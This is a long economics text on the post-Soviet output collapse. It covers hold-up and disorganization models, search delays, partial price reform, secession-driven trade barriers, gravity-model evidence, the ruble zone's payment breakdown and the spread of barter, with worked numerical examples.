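Once the best possible outside offer rises above 1, the good outcome can disappear altogether. Let c* be the best offer that a worker would turn down, and let offers range from 0 to 1.01. Then

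c* = 0.2 + 0.8 × (c*/1.01)ⁿ⁻¹

The last factor is the chance that the other n − 1 workers all stay. Suppose there are three workers, and each at first plans to leave only for an offer above 1. There is then a 2 percent chance that at least one of the other two will leave, which reduces the expected wage to 0.98. Workers with offers above 0.98 now prefer to leave, which makes departures more likely and cuts the expected wage again, to 0.96, then 0.92, 0.87 and 0.79. The process ends with each worker leaving for any offer above about 0.25, and expected output per worker at the firm is 0.21.

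With only two workers, the same process stops when c* is about 0.96, and expected output per worker is just over 0.92. Adding one more indispensable person therefore changes a small loss into a near-total collapse of the original team.

That jump partly results from the numbers Blanchard and Kremer chose. If replacements reduced output per worker to 0.50 instead of 0.20, the three-worker firm would still average 0.83. The fall to 0.21 also overstates the loss to the economy, because the people who leave produce something elsewhere, and the offers they accept average about 0.63.

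The timing of the decisions is essential. If workers could see what their colleagues did before choosing, expected output per worker would be above 0.97 with either two or three workers. The two equilibria do not require private information. They exist even when everyone has the same known offer, as long as it is between 0.20 and 1.

Blanchard and Kremer offer little evidence for this model. They mention anecdotal reports that Russian suppliers were very reluctant to deal with state firms because they had trouble getting paid. Such a supplier depends on all the others, just as the engineer does.

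### How market economies limit these failures

Western firms also depend on specialized parts and people, and often make more complex products than Soviet firms did. They lose less output to failed bargains because they have several protections, most of which the former Soviet republics could not create quickly.

Contracts are the most direct way to prevent hold-up. If the five factories could agree on prices before starting work, and a court would enforce the agreement, the metals plant would have no reason to sell its alloy to the workshop. In Russia, enforcement was weak and many firms had few assets that a court could seize, so a buyer who broke an agreement had little to lose.

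Reputation can take the place of a contract when two firms expect to do business for years. A buyer who takes advantage of a supplier today may not get parts tomorrow. But people expected many state firms to close or change suppliers, so firms had less reason to protect their reputations. The expectation that better firms will appear can therefore reduce output at existing firms before the new ones open. Blanchard and Kremer mention a similar case among nineteenth-century whalers, whose customs of cooperation began to break down as their industry collapsed.

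Cash solves the problem of workers who leave because they think others might. If the firm promises each worker a wage of 1 whatever the others do, and no outside offer is above 1, they all stay. The firm then produces enough to pay them, so the promise costs it nothing. But the workers must believe that the firm could pay them even if others left. Most state firms had little cash or credit. Foreign owners were better able to make such promises, and they could also pay suppliers on delivery.

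When there are many buyers and sellers, no single partner is indispensable. Output held up in retail trade, where new businesses could open quickly, but a plant that makes compressor parts takes longer to build. Imports can fill some of the gap. One argument for Poland's low tariffs and convertible currency in 1990 was that foreign competition would limit the power of domestic monopolies.

Mergers can also prevent hold-up, since a company does not have to bargain with its own workshop. Soviet enterprises already made many of their own inputs, but they did so to protect themselves against failures of planning. Some industrial firms even kept pigs to feed their workers, which food markets soon made unnecessary. The new danger was losing an engine part that only one supplier made, and that the supplier had previously delivered because of a friend in the ministry.

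Buying a supplier meant another difficult bargain. If four of five gearbox factories merged, the owner of the fifth could demand a large share of the gains, so no owner would want to sell early. A supplier with several customers also could not merge with each of them separately. Blanchard and Kremer conclude that firms would mostly have to develop the missing production themselves, which takes time.

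### Searching for partners and delaying investment

Output can fall even if firms that meet have no trouble agreeing on a price. Roland and Verdier (1999), in *Transition and the output fall*, assume that finding a good partner takes time and that some equipment is useful only for dealing with a particular partner. A factory that buys special tools for one customer may lose what it spent on them if that customer leaves. In their model, firms therefore invest only after finding a new long-term partner.

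Freeing prices gives all firms a reason to look for better partners at the same time. Production falls as old links break. Investment also falls, because firms wait to invest until their search is over, and machines wear out without being replaced. Suppose, for illustration, that a factory normally replaces a tenth of its machines each year. If it stops replacing them during a two-year search for a customer, it will lose a fifth of its machines.

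A firm that leaves an adequate partner for a better one may gain, but it can also leave the old partner without a customer. Since the departing firm does not bear that loss, more links may break than is good for the economy. In this model, unlike Blanchard and Kremer's, some of the disruption results from a real improvement in how firms are matched. Campos and Coricelli explain that output falls because firms cannot take advantage of the better matches immediately, and that the fall is temporary because they eventually can.

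Delayed investment would hurt machine builders in particular, because firms that put off investing stopped buying equipment. The steep fall in Russian civilian machine-building fits this explanation, though lost military orders and weak demand for the machines themselves could have had the same effect.

Later theory suggests that a temporary disruption of this kind can have lasting effects. In *Search Complementarities, Aggregate Fluctuations, and Fiscal Policy*, Fernández-Villaverde, Mandelman and colleagues (2021) model an economy in which firms search harder for partners when other firms do too. It can settle into an active state, with many partnerships and high output, or a passive one, with few partnerships and high unemployment. They built the model to study business cycles, so for the former Soviet Union it suggests only that firms might have searched too little because others were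 searching too little.

### Partly freed prices before 1992

None of these models depends on prices being wrong, but most official Soviet prices were wrong until January 1992. In *Reversing the Soviet Economic Collapse*, written as the country was breaking up, Shleifer and Vishny (1991) blame the early fall in output on the combination of two policies. The government printed money while holding official prices down, which produced shortages instead of higher prices (*repressed inflation*). From 1988 it also gave enterprises more freedom to decide what to make and whom to sell to.

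In 1990, incomes rose by about 17 percent and official prices by about 5 percent. Prices in the farmers' markets, which the state did not set, rose by 29 percent. By December, beef on the Moscow market cost nearly five times as much as in state shops, and cement more than twice as much.

Shleifer and Vishny describe three ways this reduced production. People spent time looking for goods instead of working, although officially recorded lost working time was only about a day a year per employee in industry and construction. Enterprises hoarded materials because steel kept its value better than rubles. Enterprises also preferred inputs to finished products because inputs were easier to resell and a director could always tell the authorities that some other part was missing. Between 1985 and 1989, the ratio of intermediate goods to final goods in stock rose from 4.7 to 6.2.

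Suppliers also diverted goods to customers who paid more. According to the head of one oil distribution company, refineries were selling to private cooperatives, which resold the oil at three times the state price while official customers faced shortages.

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The Transition to a Market Economy*, show why this diversion can reduce total output. Suppose, again with invented figures, that after other costs a ton of timber is worth 10 rubles to a state factory that makes furniture and 5 rubles to a cooperative that makes crates. Under partial reform, the cooperative can bid freely, but the factory may pay no more than the state price of 3 rubles. The cooperative offers 4 and gets the timber, and the economy loses 5 rubles of output. If the factory could also bid freely, it would outbid the cooperative, as the buyer who values a good most usually can in an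 ordinary market.

Failed deliveries became much more common. In the first quarter of 1989, suppliers failed to deliver 1.1 billion rubles' worth of contracted goods. The figure rose to 2.5 billion a year later and to 10 billion in the first quarter of 1991, though part of the last increase may reflect higher wholesale prices. Over the same period, the share of enterprises that broke their contracts rose from 9 to 13 to 24 percent. Shleifer and Vishny recognize that these figures include more than diversion, because many suppliers failed to deliver only after their own suppliers had failed to deliver to them.

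Construction was especially vulnerable because builders needed many inputs and competed for them with private customers. Each ruble of state spending on construction brought 95 kopecks' worth of new capacity into use in 1987, but 86 in 1990. At some sites, most of the materials rusted or rotted while builders waited for the rest.

Shleifer and Vishny recommended freeing prices quickly, above all for materials and parts, and giving every firm equal access to suppliers and transport. They thought this might reverse the collapse if governments also stopped printing money and let the new markets work. Blanchard and Kremer, however, argue that completely free prices can reduce production in the short run. In their pricing model, the state firm can offer its suppliers any price, but production still stops because the firm doesn't know what they would accept.

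Partial price reform explains the disruption between 1988 and 1991 well, but it explains later years less well, because Russian output kept falling long after January 1992. Blanchard and Kremer also point out that firms still reported shortages of materials years after governments had freed nearly all prices, although what those reports measure is open to dispute. The two accounts are compatible, because price controls gave suppliers a reason to abandon their old customers, and after the controls ended, firms still had to bargain with partners they could not replace.

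### China and the case for gradual reform

China's reforms were also partial, but its output grew rapidly. They began at the end of 1978 without a detailed plan. Under the *dual-track* system, firms first had to meet their planned deliveries at planned prices, and could then buy and sell at market prices. The government phased out the planned part, and most prices were free of state control by the mid-1990s.

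On paper, the Soviet state orders introduced after 1987 resembled China's quotas, covering part of a factory's output and leaving the rest to its managers. A major difference was that the Chinese government could still enforce its quotas. Soviet officials were losing that power, so suppliers could divert even the goods they owed under the plan.

A government can keep suppliers from leaving without having full control. In the example with four suppliers and alternatives worth up to 1, a penalty of 0.25 for failing to deliver would be enough to make all of them supply the state firm, even if the government did not know what any supplier's alternative was worth. But if some alternatives were worth much more than 1, the same penalty could keep resources in the state firm when they would produce more elsewhere.

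Blanchard and Kremer give enforced quotas as one of three reasons for China's success. China was also less industrialized, and Mao Zedong's government had deliberately spread industry across many small factories, so fewer firms depended on a single partner. The Chinese government was also committed to keeping state firms alive, with subsidies if necessary, which gave suppliers a reason to protect long-term relations.

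Campos and Coricelli list other differences that have little to do with bargaining. China was poorer and more agricultural, traded less with the Soviet bloc, and did not change its political system at the same time. They also cite research on how the two governments organized industry. The Soviet Union used specialized ministries, while China relied more on regional governments, which could try out reforms locally. Local governments could also encourage new businesses, including the township and village enterprises that competed with state firms.

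These differences make it impossible to credit China's growth to the dual-track system alone. Economists also disagree about what the theory of partial reform implies for China. Lin, Cai and Li, in *The Lessons of China's Transition to a Market Economy*, cite the 1992 paper by Murphy and colleagues as an example of the view that piecemeal reform defeats itself, but Murphy and colleagues say their model explains why partial reform worked in China and failed in Russia. Lin and colleagues also note that China's fast growth came with an increasingly serious boom-and-bust cycle.

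In a 1997 version of their paper, Roland and Verdier find that gradual liberalization through a dual-track system may avoid or reduce the temporary fall in output, which in their model happens when all firms search for new partners at once.

Blanchard and Kremer make a narrower argument for gradual reform. If suppliers expect a state firm to close, they may abandon it now, while it is still more productive than anything that could replace it. A credible promise of subsidies can prevent this by making the firm's survival more likely. The promise must not have a fixed end date. If everyone knew the firm would close in December, suppliers would have no future business to protect that month, so they would have less reason to cooperate in November, and so on back to the present.

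Whether such subsidies make sense depends on how quickly private firms are likely to develop. If efficient private firms will appear soon, keeping the old firms alive for years costs more than it saves. If private firms will take a very long time to attract suppliers, the state firms don't need help yet. Blanchard and Kremer's case for subsidies applies between these extremes, when private firms can draw suppliers away but will remain less productive than the state firms for some time.

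Even then, Blanchard and Kremer advise against subsidies. State firms that receive them have less reason to change, and the taxes that pay for them slow the growth of private firms. Governments may also be unable to end subsidies gradually. In 1997, Blanchard and Kremer thought it was probably too late to restore the old supply networks in most of the former Soviet Union, but that a future reforming government in Cuba or North Korea might still be able to preserve some of its own.

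## How secession and new borders cut trade between the republics

Two factories could fail to agree on a deal even in the same city, but if they were in different republics, politicians could also block a delivery that both firms wanted. The republics' governments began doing this before the Soviet Union dissolved, for practical as well as nationalist reasons.

### Why republics began to withhold goods

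Officials in the republics had always been able to keep some especially valuable goods at home instead of sending them to other republics as planned, because Moscow could not monitor every shipment. Suesse (2018), in *Breaking the Unbreakable Union*, uses a theoretical model to explain why this became common only when republics might leave the union. As long as the republics expected to keep trading indefinitely, a republic that withheld meat one year could expect its partners to withhold tractors the next. Once secession was possible, its leaders had less future trade to lose by withholding goods.

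Suppose, with invented figures, that the leaders of a republic gain 15 million rubles by keeping a year's meat at home. The other republics respond by withholding goods worth 5 million rubles a year for as long as the union lasts. If p is the chance that the union survives any given year, then

expected further years of union = p / (1 − p)

| Chance that the union survives each year | Expected further years | Expected cost of withholding (million rubles) | Gain from withholding (million rubles) |
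|---|---|---|---|
| 98 percent | 49 | 245 | 15 |
| 90 percent | 9 | 45 | 15 |
| 75 percent | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| 50 percent | 1 | 5 | 15 |

The leaders keep delivering until the union's yearly chance of survival drops below 75 percent. Even leaders who do not want independence stop delivering if they think the union will soon break up, and each republic that prepares to leave makes a breakup more likely.

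Suesse tested the argument on trade between the republics from 1987 to 1991, using a *gravity model*, which predicts trade between two places from their economic size and the distance between them. According to *New EHES Working paper* (2014), Suesse's summary of an earlier version of the study, the timing of each republic's declaration of autonomy served as the measure of how likely it was to secede. The more likely a republic was to secede, the more its trade with the others fell. The economic breakup therefore began before December 1991 and followed the internal borders.

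This comparison also helps to separate the effect of secession from that of the general shortage of goods. Shortages gave officials in every republic a reason to hoard, so they cannot easily explain why trade fell most in the republics closest to leaving.

A republic might still have been readier to secede because it had never fitted well into Soviet trade. To address this possible reverse causation, Suesse used an *instrument*, something that affects the likelihood of secession but should affect trade only through secession. The instrument was the share of school textbooks printed in the republic's own language instead of Russian. Republics that used less Russian were more eager to secede, and their trade fell more. The estimated effect of secession was larger with the instrument than without it.

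Textbook language may have affected trade in ways other than through secession. Where fewer people had studied in Russian, directors may have had more trouble finding new suppliers in other republics, whatever the politicians did. Using textbook language as an instrument for secession rules out the simplest form of reverse causation, but it does not prove that politicians withheld all the missing goods.

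Suesse also finds that withheld trade explains up to 30 percent of the differences in GDP growth between the republics during the breakup. This figure does not measure how much of the overall fall in output came from withheld trade, because a loss that hit every republic equally would not show up in a comparison between them.

### Export limits, customs posts and bribes

After the union dissolved, price reform gave governments a new reason to stop goods at the border. Many of Russia's neighbors freed their prices later than Russia did, and while they still used the ruble, traders could easily exploit the price gaps. If a loaf of bread cost 3 rubles in Minsk and 10 rubles across the border in Smolensk, a trader could fill a truck in Minsk and sell the bread in Russia.

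Gros argues that this kind of trading should have been welcome, because it put pressure on the slower governments to free their prices. Instead, governments set up border controls to stop it. In 1992 and 1993 most of the restrictions on trade within the CIS were quotas, not tariffs. For a factory that needs a particular part, a quota can be much worse than a tariff, because a tariff makes the part more expensive, but once the quota is used up the factory cannot get the part at any price.

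By 1994–95, tariffs had largely replaced the quantity limits. Traders also faced contradictory rules on value-added tax and the whims of customs officials, which Gros considers the most serious obstacle. The CIS governments ratified a treaty for a customs union, with free trade among members and a common tariff on outside goods, but never created it. Russian officials did not want the other members to be able to outvote them on tariffs, and the other governments did not want to leave the decision to Russia. Until 1994, Russian officials also insisted on keeping their export tariffs, which held down the price of oil and gas inside Russia.

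According to the Jamestown Foundation, Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbaev, estimated at a CIS meeting that members carried out at most 5 to 10 percent of the organization's decisions. He also complained that Russia charged high rates to transport other members' goods.

Soviet supply lines were long, so freight rates mattered, and planners had kept them low through large hidden subsidies. After 1991 rates rose, and trains between Russia and the other CIS countries ran less often and took longer. Governments closed some borders altogether because of wars or security fears. Integrated power grids in the South Caucasus and Central Asia also broke up.

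Unofficial charges added to the cost. Linn cites a 2003 estimate that a Kyrgyz truck had to pay $1,500 in bribes and informal fees to cross Kazakhstan. That is 3 percent of the value of a $50,000 load, but 30 percent of a $5,000 load of onions, which could easily be more than the trader's profit. The estimate dates from more than a decade after the breakup, so it is weak evidence about the first collapse in trade, but it shows how long the barriers lasted.

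### Barriers inside Russia and Ukraine

Trade barriers also appeared inside the new countries. In 1992 some Russian regional governments passed laws that conflicted with federal law, charged tariffs on goods crossing their territory from other regions, and refused to send tax revenue to Moscow. In Ukraine, provincial governments tried to keep essential products within their provinces and to protect their own enterprises from competitors elsewhere. Drivers in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan encountered official and unofficial checkpoints.

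Communication within Russia deteriorated too. Mail traffic fell by 83 percent between 1990 and 1996, and the telephone network had been poor since Soviet times. A director who lost a supplier needed to find another, often in a distant city, just as it was becoming harder to reach anyone there.

These internal barriers make it harder to measure how much the new national borders reduced trade. If trade within Russia was also shrinking, comparing it with cross-border trade shows only how much more cross-border trade fell.

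### Trade across the Russian border

The Soviet breakup gave economists an unusual chance to study what a border does to trade, because they could observe the same trading partners with and without one. Djankov and Freund (2000), in *Disintegration*, studied trade among nine Russian regions and the fourteen other republics. Their basic gravity model is

ln(trade) = a + b·ln(seller's income) + c·ln(buyer's income) + d·ln(distance) + k·R

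R is 1 when both partners are in Russia and 0 when one is in another republic. The coefficient k therefore measures how much more two Russian regions trade with each other than a Russian region trades with a partner in another republic, when incomes and distance are the same.

From 1987 to 1990, trade among Russian regions did not differ significantly from what the model predicted, and if anything was slightly lower. From 1994 to 1996, Russian regions traded about 60 percent more with each other than with the other republics. In 1996, for example, k was 0.46, which means 58 percent more trade (e^0.46 ≈ 1.58). The unadjusted share also rose. Other Russian regions accounted for about 65 percent of an average region's trade within the Soviet Union before the breakup, and about 80 percent of its trade within the same area afterward.

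The finding for 1987 to 1990 does not contradict Suesse, because Djankov and Freund left 1991 out of their estimates and combined all fourteen republics, including those that were slow to declare autonomy. In a 1998 version of the paper, they also found that trade had begun adjusting to independence before it happened.

Djankov and Freund conclude that tariffs were the main cause of the new gap. When they added tariffs to the model, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Russian regions also traded about as much with countries that had signed free-trade agreements with Russia as they did with each other.

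The apparent effect of tariffs may reflect other barriers, however. A government that signed a free-trade agreement with Russia probably also had fewer export limits and more cooperative customs officials. Barter is another problem because firms undervalued barter deals to avoid taxes and tariffs. Djankov and Freund think this affected trade inside Russia and trade across its border about equally. But only goods that crossed the border faced tariffs, which gave firms an extra reason to undervalue them, so the true gap may have been smaller than 60 percent.

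### How far trade fell

Trade among the CIS countries fell by 83 to 84 percent between 1991 and 1993, according to Freinkman, Polyakov and Revenco's *Trade Performance and Regional Integration of the CIS Countries*, as cited by Linn. Nazarbaev put the decline since 1991 at 70 percent. Gros thinks trade probably fell by much more than half, but that the exact figure is impossible to document. Fidrmuc and Fidrmuc also warn in *Disintegration and Trade* (2000) that estimates for the early 1990s vary widely and that high inflation makes them hard to compare with later figures.

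Accounts of the collapse often give an even larger drop. According to Metcalf (1997), whom Linn cites, exports among the former Soviet republics fell 94 percent, from $320 billion in 1990 to $20 billion in 1992. Much of that apparent drop may come from converting rubles into dollars. A dollar was worth about 0.6 rubles at the official rate in 1990 and more than 400 rubles by the end of 1992.

Suppose a plant ships identical loads of tractors in 1990 and 1992. The 1990 load is priced at 600,000 rubles, or $1 million at the official rate. By 1992 the price has risen twentyfold to 12 million rubles, but a dollar now costs 200 rubles, so the load is worth only $60,000. Recorded trade in dollars has fallen by 94 percent, even though the plant shipped just as many tractors.

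Trade between the republics did fall in real terms, but $320 billion is a poor starting point for measuring the decline. According to Gros, this trade was 21 percent of Soviet GNP in 1988. He also uses a deliberately low estimate of Soviet income, $2,500 a person, or about $710 billion in all. At that valuation, the trade was worth about $150 billion, so the fall to $20 billion was 87 percent. Even this probably overstates the decline, because the ruble was unusually cheap in 1992, which made that year's trade look smaller in dollars than it was.

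The 84 percent estimate may also be somewhat too high. If trade across the Russian border fell by 84 percent, and comparable trade within Russia was then 60 percent larger than the remaining cross-border trade, trade within Russia must have fallen by about 74 percent. Yet Russian freight traffic fell by only 42 percent between 1991 and 1997. The figures don't have to match exactly, because the periods differ and lower incomes and distance account for part of the decline in the gravity model. A fall of between two-thirds and four-fifths in the quantity of goods traded between the republics seems plausible, but nobody has measured it well.

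### Was the trade artificial?

Some economists in the early 1990s argued that the collapse of this trade was no great loss, because planners had created it and much of it would never have existed in a market. On this view, the new countries should have introduced their own currencies at once and let the old trade disappear.

The volume of trade lends this view some support. Fidrmuc and Fidrmuc compared trade between former Soviet republics with "normal" trade, the level a gravity model predicts from the countries' sizes and the distance between them. They estimated the model on trade among the richer market economies and selected countries in Central and Eastern Europe. Around the time of the breakup, trade among Russia, Ukraine and Belarus was about 43 times the normal level, and so was trade among the three Baltic countries.

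Regions of the same country usually trade far more with each other than with foreign regions, so it would be wrong to conclude that 42 out of every 43 rubles of trade were artificial. Fidrmuc and Fidrmuc cite an estimate that Canadian provinces traded 22 times more with each other than with American states of similar size and distance. Their figure for Slovenia and Croatia, when both were still in Yugoslavia, was 24.

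The cheap ruble probably inflated the Soviet figure too, since the data for these countries begin in 1992. If two countries' currencies trade at half their long-run value, the dollar value of each country's GDP halves. A gravity model predicts trade roughly in proportion to the product of the two GDPs, so its prediction falls to about a quarter. Recorded trade falls by only half, so the ratio of recorded to predicted trade roughly doubles.

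The level of trade between the republics was unusual, but it followed an ordinary pattern. Gros applied a gravity model to all 210 flows between pairs of republics in 1987 and found that the republics' output, their area, the distance between them and whether they shared a border explained more than 90 percent of the variation.

Gros disagrees with Djankov and Freund about whether planners paid enough attention to distance, although their estimates for the Soviet period are almost the same. Both studies find that doubling the distance between two places reduced trade by about a quarter, other factors being equal. Gros compares this with a similar estimate for Western Europe in the 1960s and concludes that the Soviet pattern was fairly normal. Djankov and Freund compare it with the larger effects that most studies find and attribute the difference to heavily subsidized transport.

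Later evidence favors Djankov and Freund. By the mid-1990s, doubling the distance reduced trade by about 55 percent, much closer to the usual estimates. Poor rail service and border delays may explain part of the change, but some long-distance trade had clearly depended on cheap freight.

Gros also argues that transport and communications made up 6.1 percent of Soviet output, compared with 6.5 percent in the European Union, which suggests that Soviet transport was not excessive. But subsidized freight rates would make the Soviet share look small, and the Soviet economy moved much more freight than the American one, which is hard to reconcile with Gros's conclusion.

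Under Soviet rule, the republics traded about four times as much with each other as with the rest of the world. Gros expected most of this trade to disappear eventually. Using a model, he estimated that in the long run an average former republic would do only 15.3 percent of its trade with the others. About half would be with the European Community and Scandinavia, mainly because their economies were so much larger.

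He objects to the speed of the change. If a republic's total trade stayed the same while the other republics' share fell from 80 percent to 15.3 percent, its trade with them would fall by about 81 percent, close to the recorded fall between 1991 and 1993. The change Gros expected in the long run seems to have happened in about two years, before most firms could find new customers and suppliers.

Some republics found new markets quickly. By about 1994, the European Union and Scandinavia accounted for two-thirds of Estonia's trade. In 1987, only 16 percent of its trade had been with countries outside the Soviet Union. But Estonia was close to these markets and had reformed faster than the other republics. The landlocked Central Asian republics had to send their goods through several other countries, where they faced many of the same barriers that had cut them off from their old customers.

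Russian regions kept trading with countries covered by the free-trade agreements about as much as with each other. If buyers had simply stopped wanting Soviet goods, removing tariffs should have made little difference. This is further evidence that not all the lost trade was artificial, so both sides probably still wanted at least some of the trade that disappeared across other borders.

The Kostroma Educational Farm, northeast of Moscow, shows how trade could be both inefficient and useful. Clifford Gaddy, an economist who visited in 1991 and again in August 1992, gave his notes to Linn. The farm had 250,000 chickens on his first visit but only 150,000 on his second, because deliveries of special feed from Ukraine had stopped. The director, Kasapanov, blamed the breakup of the union rather than the market reforms. He had given some chickens to workers and their families, but they could take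 only a small part of the surplus. The farm also now had to pay hard currency for spare parts for its East German cattle equipment.

This is one director's explanation, and an export limit, a payment problem or a better offer from another buyer might also have contributed. A farm near Moscow might also have bought its feed closer to home if freight prices had reflected the full cost of transport. But the chickens had value, and with a few years' notice the farm might have found another feed mill before it had to give up 100,000 of them.

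## How the payment system failed

From 1992, buyers often could not get money to sellers across the new borders, even when the two firms had agreed on a price and no official blocked the sale. Payment became difficult inside each country too.

### Two kinds of ruble

Soviet enterprises used two kinds of money and could not freely exchange one for the other. They paid their workers in banknotes and paid one another in *non-cash* rubles, which were entries in the books of Gosbank, the state bank. When a factory shipped goods under the plan, Gosbank transferred the price from the buyer's account to the seller's. A director with a full account could not withdraw these rubles to buy steel that the planners had assigned to someone else. If a buyer ran short, Gosbank normally lent it the money, so suppliers had little reason to check whether a customer could pay.

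The system worked across the whole country because Gosbank kept both the buyer's and the seller's accounts. A factory in Kyrgyzstan could pay a plant in Estonia as easily as one across the street. When Gosbank broke up, Soviet firms therefore had almost no experience with foreign exchange or judging a customer's credit.

### Fifteen central banks and one currency

Gosbank had a head office in each republic. Moscow lost control of these offices during 1991, and they became central banks, each able to lend rubles to its own government and factories. Gros describes why this tempted each republic to expand credit. If a republic with 5 percent of all ruble credit doubled its lending, its borrowers had twice as much to spend, but total credit grew by only 5 percent. Most of the resulting inflation fell on the other republics.

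The new central banks could create only non-cash rubles, because all the banknote presses were in Russia. A factory might have plenty of credit to pay suppliers while its bank had too few notes to pay wages. Cash was therefore worth more than money in an account, though Gros cites anecdotal evidence that the premium rarely exceeded 30 to 50 percent.

Russian officials feared that credit from other post-Soviet countries would push up prices in Russia. In 1992 the Central Bank of Russia began routing payments from each country through a separate account in Moscow. When a Ukrainian factory bought Russian oil, its bank sent a payment order to the National Bank of Ukraine in Kyiv, which sent these orders in large sacks to a computing center in Moscow. Until July, Russian banks credited the sellers automatically, except when the payment came from the Baltics. By then Russia had built up a surplus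 on these accounts equal to 5 percent of its GDP.

In July the Russian central bank limited how much each country could owe. The other governments did not take the limits seriously, because they expected Russian exporters to press for more credit, and many reached their limits within two or three months. The central bank then processed each day's payments from an indebted country only up to the amount of payments going the other way, so a Ukrainian firm could have enough rubles in its account and still be unable to pay its Russian supplier.

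The countries that still used the ruble had a strong reason to keep it. Russia charged them roughly its domestic price for oil, while countries outside the ruble zone were supposed to pay the world price, which was two to five times higher. In May 1992 most CIS governments agreed to set up a joint central bank council, but they could not agree on voting. Russia wanted votes to reflect economic size, and the others wanted one vote per country. The governments signed an agreement that bound only members that agreed to be bound, and they never carried it out.

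Estonia introduced its own currency in June 1992, and Ukraine broke with the ruble in November. In July 1993 the Russian central bank announced that it would withdraw all banknotes issued before 1992. It would supply new ones only to countries that put their monetary and budget policies under Russian control. Many governments first said they would accept these terms, but after reading the details they all chose their own currencies.

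Gros disputes the view, held by the IMF and the Russian government, that Russia could not control inflation while other countries used the ruble. In 1992 the money supply of the other ruble countries, excluding Ukraine, grew no faster than Russia's. Their wages fell from about two-thirds of the Russian level at the end of 1991 to about half by mid-1993, which would be odd if their central banks had been printing money faster. Russia also controlled the banknotes and could block incoming payments, so it gave its neighbors credit by choice. Gros is probably right about inflation, but blocking payments to protect Russia from its neighbors' credit also stopped ordinary payments for parts and materials.

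### Why balancing every pair of countries shrinks trade

The Moscow accounts were *bilateral*, which meant a country could not use what it earned from one partner to pay another. Suppose, with invented figures, that Belarus sells tractors to Kazakhstan, Kazakhstan sells ore to Ukraine and Ukraine sells steel to Belarus, with each flow worth 100 million rubles. Each buyer also sells its supplier 40 million rubles' worth of goods.

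| Pair of countries | Larger flow | Smaller flow | Total if the pair must balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus and Kazakhstan | 100 | 40 | 80 |
| Kazakhstan and Ukraine | 100 | 40 | 80 |
| Ukraine and Belarus | 100 | 40 | 80 |
| All three pairs | 300 | 120 | 240 |

Each country exports and imports 140 million rubles' worth of goods, so none is overspending. But if each pair has to balance and no one can quickly increase the smaller flow, the larger flow must shrink from 100 million rubles to 40 million. Total trade then falls from 420 million rubles to 240 million, or by 43 percent. A shared clearing office could prevent this without lending any money. Kazakhstan owes Belarus 60 million, Belarus owes Ukraine 60 million and Ukraine owes Kazakhstan 60 million, so the debts cancel.

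Gros used data on trade between the republics in 1987 to estimate the effect of forcing each pair of countries to balance its trade. Trade among ten CIS countries other than Russia would have fallen by about 30 percent. When he included Russia and allowed for its large surplus, the lost trade came to 1.5 percent of Russia's output and an average of 6.5 percent of the other countries' output.

He suggests that a better payment system might have prevented a fifth to a quarter of the fall in output. That estimate is shaky because it treats each ruble of lost trade as a ruble of lost output. A factory loses less than a ruble of output if it can buy a similar product at home, but it can lose far more if the missing import is a part it cannot replace.

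### The Interstate Bank

In January 1993, CIS leaders meeting in Minsk signed an agreement to create an Interstate Bank, which would act as a clearing office for ten member countries. Each day the bank would have calculated each country's net debt or credit with all the others combined. A country could have owed up to one month's export earnings. Beyond that, it would have had to pay in Russian rubles or in *hard currency*, such as dollars or German marks, which sellers accept almost anywhere.

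The bank never began operating. Gros argues that this was partly because most of the gain from any one government's effort to set it up would have gone to the other members, so none took the lead. Russia had the least to gain because it ran a surplus with nearly everyone and had more power when it dealt with its neighbors one at a time.

Officials at the Russian central bank also stood to lose their power to decide which foreign payments went through, a valuable power in a corrupt administration. Some radical reformers in the Russian government opposed the new bank because they expected it to bring more demands for cheap Russian credit, although its charter ruled out lending beyond the agreed limits. They also thought a fully convertible ruble would make it unnecessary, but firms needed a way to pay each other in 1993, before such a ruble existed.

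### The hay-baler factory

Without a clearing system, a firm that wanted to buy from another former republic often needed hard currency. The hay-baler factory in Bishkek had none, because the farms that bought its balers paid in rubles. Estonia's new currency, the kroon, was fixed at eight to the German mark, so an Estonian firm had little use for rubles that were quickly losing value.

The compressor parts the factory could no longer buy from Estonia may have cost very little compared with the half of its production it lost. If, to use invented figures, a finished baler sold for $1,000 and the part cost $30, the factory would have needed $15,000 to buy 500 parts and would have lost $500,000 in sales without them. Even if a bank had lent it the $15,000, the factory would have had no dollars to repay the loan, because farms would have paid for the balers in rubles. The makers of its other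 parts would also have lost half their orders.

According to Linn, the Russian plant that made the same part kept supplying the factory for a while through barter. But it could not make up for the lost Estonian deliveries. Doing so would have meant roughly doubling its shipments to a customer that could not pay in money.

This is a single case, and farms that were losing money probably wanted fewer balers anyway. But weak demand does not easily explain why production dropped suddenly when the deliveries stopped. Both suppliers still existed, and the factory's problem with the Estonian one was how to pay it.

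### Unpaid bills and the spread of barter

Payments also broke down between firms in the same country. A steel mill waiting for money from a truck factory may be unable to pay the coal mine that supplies it, and the mine then cannot pay its workers. In Russia, *arrears*, or overdue bills and taxes, grew rapidly in 1992 and 1993 and reached almost 10 percent of GDP.

Barter spread later. Marin (2004), in *Law in Transition and Development*, cites a regular survey of Russian industrial firms in which barter and other substitutes for money rose from 8 percent of sales in 1992 to 54 percent in mid-1998. These substitutes included promissory notes and *offsets*, in which two parties cancel what they owe each other. Barter is awkward because a machine builder that needs steel must find a steel mill that wants machines or can pass them on. Economists disagree about why so many firms accepted it.

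### Bartered goods as a hostage

One explanation for barter is that it kept useful production going when firms had no cash and could not trust each other to repay debts. In *Disorganization and Financial Collapse*, Marin and Schnitzer (1999) start from Blanchard and Kremer's account of hold-up but reverse the roles, so that the buyer spends money first and the supplier can take advantage of the buyer.

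Suppose an input is worth 100 rubles to a buyer, and the supplier has no other use for it. The buyer must first spend 60 rubles on finding the supplier and adapting its own machines. If the two firms later split the 100 rubles equally, the buyer gets only 50. The buyer expects this, so it doesn't spend the 60 rubles and nothing is produced.

Now suppose the buyer has no cash and can pay only after selling its own product. If it refuses to pay, collecting the debt will cost the supplier 70 rubles in lawyers, bribes or gangsters. Even if the agreed price is the full 100 rubles, the buyer can offer 30 and the supplier will accept, because it would have only 30 left after forcing the buyer to pay in full. The buyer keeps 70 rubles, which covers the 60 it spent. A shortage of cash can therefore save a deal by giving the weaker side some bargaining power.

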